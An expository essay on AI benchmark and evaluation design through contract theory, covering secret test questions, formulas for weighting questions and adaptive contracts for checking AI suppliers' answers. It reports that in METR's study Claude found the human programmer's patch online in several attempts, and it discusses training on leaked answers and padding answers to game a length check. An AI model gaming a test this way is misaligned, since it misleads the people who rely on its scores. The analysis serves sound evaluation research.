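A company can't train its model on questions that only the evaluator has seen. Keeping questions secret differs from the opaque schemes of contract theory because the evaluator can still announce what the test covers and how much each part counts. After its first audit, OpenAI called for more benchmarks of this kind. In its own benchmark, GDPval, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources.

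Test questions tend not to stay secret. Many models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send a company the questions to test its model, and the company can keep them and use them to prepare for the next test. Even when the test stays secret, the answer may be public. In METR's 2025 study, Claude couldn't see the tests, but in several attempts it found the human programmer's patch online, and METR had to discard those attempts.

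Secret questions are also harder to correct. OpenAI's engineers could read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, so they could show that many were broken. If a secret benchmark rejected correct work, the company that lost points would have no way to prove it. Buyers would have to trust the evaluator, as a worker has to trust a supervisor. An evaluator that also sold services to the companies it ranked would have a reason to favour its customers. A reasonable compromise is to keep questions secret while they are in use and publish them once they are replaced.

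New questions stop companies from memorising old answers, but they don't change what the scoring rewards. Chatbot Arena renews its questions constantly, yet a company can still learn which style of answer wins votes. Changing the questions also makes progress harder to track. If this year's model scores 60% on this year's questions and last year's model scored 50% on last year's, the new questions may simply be easier. The evaluator has to run the old model on the new questions to find out.

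### How much each question should count

Most benchmarks give every question the same weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, used Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to work out better weights. In their version, a company puts amounts a = (a₁, a₂, …) into activities such as training on more text or on worked examples. A table of numbers, A, records how much a unit of each activity raises the score on each question. The scores are

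y = Aa + ε

where the noise ε has variances and covariances Σ. The designer gives the questions weights v, so the total score is v·y. The company's costs are aᵀCa/2, where C records how costly the activities are. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number.) The company dislikes risk by an amount r, since an expensive training run may disappoint. Its payoff is

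v·Aa − aᵀCa/2 − r vᵀΣv/2

It adds to each activity until the marginal cost equals the gain in the total score, which means that Ca = Aᵀv. The amounts it chooses are

a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

and the average scores become Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. The entries of M are large for questions on which a company can improve cheaply, and for pairs of questions that the same activity improves.

If a point on each question is worth w to society, value less the costs of effort and risk is

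w·Mv − vᵀMv/2 − r vᵀΣv/2

A small change in the weights makes no difference to this when Mw = Mv + rΣv, so the best weights are

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

For a single question, M is a number x and Σ is a variance s, which gives

v = xw / (x + rs)

When x and w are both 1, this is the formula from the oldest model, 1/(1 + rs). If rs is also 1, the best weight is 1/2. If the question is three times as easy to improve (x = 3), the best weight rises to 3/4, because each unit of weight brings more improvement for the same risk. If x is 1/3, the best weight falls to 1/4.

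When a benchmark has only one question, its weight hardly matters in practice, because halving every company's score leaves the ranking the same and the designer can't control how many sales depend on it. With several questions, the relative weights do matter. Suppose that one activity raises the scores on two questions equally, but only the second question has any value. The second score is noisy, with rs equal to 9, while rs for the first is 1. The formula gives the first question a weight of 9/19 and the second a weight of 1/19. This follows Holmström's informativeness principle, since the first question is the better indicator of the same useful activity.

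Haupt and colleagues estimated the inputs to the weights separately for OLMES, a collection of common question sets, but didn't calculate the weights for a real benchmark. To estimate value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI for, and had a language model match the OLMES questions to kinds of work. Only 6% of the matches fell on work where people welcomed AI both as a helper and as a replacement, while 27% to 29% fell on work where they wanted little or none. Each of the 52 mathematics questions in their comparison scored below at least one general-knowledge question on both counts.

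To estimate the resources needed for improvement, they compared versions of a small model given different amounts of each kind of training. The training that needed the fewest resources was worked examples for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for about a third, and more general text for the remaining 14%. To estimate noise, they compared copies of an even smaller model that differed only in the random choices made during training. Some question sets were much noisier than others. After adjustment for difficulty, results on a set whose wrong answers were designed to look plausible varied about three times as much as on a standard set of exam questions.

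These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how size would change the results. The low value of mathematics also comes from asking only workers. Scientists and students might have answered differently.

Haupt and colleagues argue that equal weights steer companies towards questions on which training with worked examples is cheap, and that better weights would counteract this. But other things being equal, their formula gives those questions more weight, so it would steer companies further in the same direction.

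A more serious limit is that the model counts every extra point on a valued question as valuable, however the company obtained it. Suppose a company can raise its score on a question either by building a more capable AI system or by training on the leaked answer. A unit of either activity adds one point, but only the first creates value. When w and rs both equal 1, the formula and the true optimum move in opposite directions.

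| | Weight from the formula | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leaked answer costs as much to learn as real improvement | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Leaked answer costs a ninth as much | 10/11 | 1/11 |

Under the formula, the leak counts as a sign that performance on the question has become easier to improve. Baker's model avoids this error because it separates each activity's effect on the measure from its effect on value. If f is the value of a unit of each activity, the best weights are (M + rΣ)⁻¹AC⁻¹f. To use these weights, the designer would have to know which activities create value. That can't be learned from a score, and METR learned it by reading what the AI model had done.

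### Paying for a second look

Expert review takes time and money, so a buyer wants to use it only where it helps most. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who gets answers from an AI supplier but can't see which model produced them. The supplier is tempted to run a cheap model and charge for a good one. The buyer first checks each answer cheaply. Depending on the result, the contract either sets the payment at once or calls for a more expensive evaluation and bases the payment on that. The supplier never has to pay the buyer.

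An expensive evaluation can use up the entire gain from a trade. Suppose a good model's answer is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the supplier $1, while a cheap model's answer costs nothing and is worthless. A cheap check can't distinguish the two answers, and a full evaluation costs $1. The buyer therefore has to pay $1 for a good answer and another $1 to verify it, which leaves no gain. If the buyer and supplier had trusted each other, they could have shared a gain of $1.

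In theory, the buyer could evaluate answers at random. If she evaluates one answer in ten and pays $10 for each good one she finds, the supplier still earns $1 per answer on average, but evaluation costs her only 10 cents per answer. If she evaluates one in 100 and pays $100, it costs her one cent. This resembles Mirrlees's scheme of rare and drastic punishments and is just as impractical, because few suppliers would work for a small chance of a huge payment. Saig and colleagues therefore also consider contracts in which an evaluation can only reduce the payment. Under such a contract, the buyer in this example gains nothing from evaluating at random. She would do best to evaluate every answer, which would again leave her with nothing.

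A buyer can gain by using a cheap, partly informative check to decide when to pay for an expensive one. Saig and colleagues tested this with data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which evaluators compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. The supplier could run any of three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison. The researchers assumed an answer was worth $2 if it beat the reference. In the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for each long answer without a comparison. She sends short answers for comparison and pays 47 cents for each one that wins. The supplier then earns most by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the cheap check.

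In a second case, based on SWE-bench data, the buyer runs two tests on a supplier's code and can then run eight more. If tests are cheap, she should run the extra eight when the code passes both of the first two. If tests cost more, she should run the extra eight only when the code fails both, presumably because a good model rarely fails both, so she rarely has to pay for more tests. If tests are very expensive, she should never run the extra eight.

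METR's code review had the same two stages, since its maintainers mostly read only patches that had passed the automatic tests. Judging by the averages its results imply, this saves the maintainers from reading about 42% of the patches. But an unfair test can reject a good patch before anyone reads it.

The supplier in these models decides only which AI model to run. A real supplier could also game the length check. If it expects a short answer to lose the comparison, it can pad the answer past 250 characters and collect 3 cents for certain. Padding pays whenever the short answer has less than about a 6% chance of winning. Length would then be weaker evidence of which model the supplier had used, and the buyer would have to revise the contract.

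The buyer may also cheat if she arranges the human comparison herself, because she can save 47 cents by reporting that a good answer lost. MacLeod studied this problem. To prevent it, the contract needs a neutral evaluator or results that both sides can see. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the buyer observes the quality of the work directly, in which case she would need neither a benchmark nor a reviewer.
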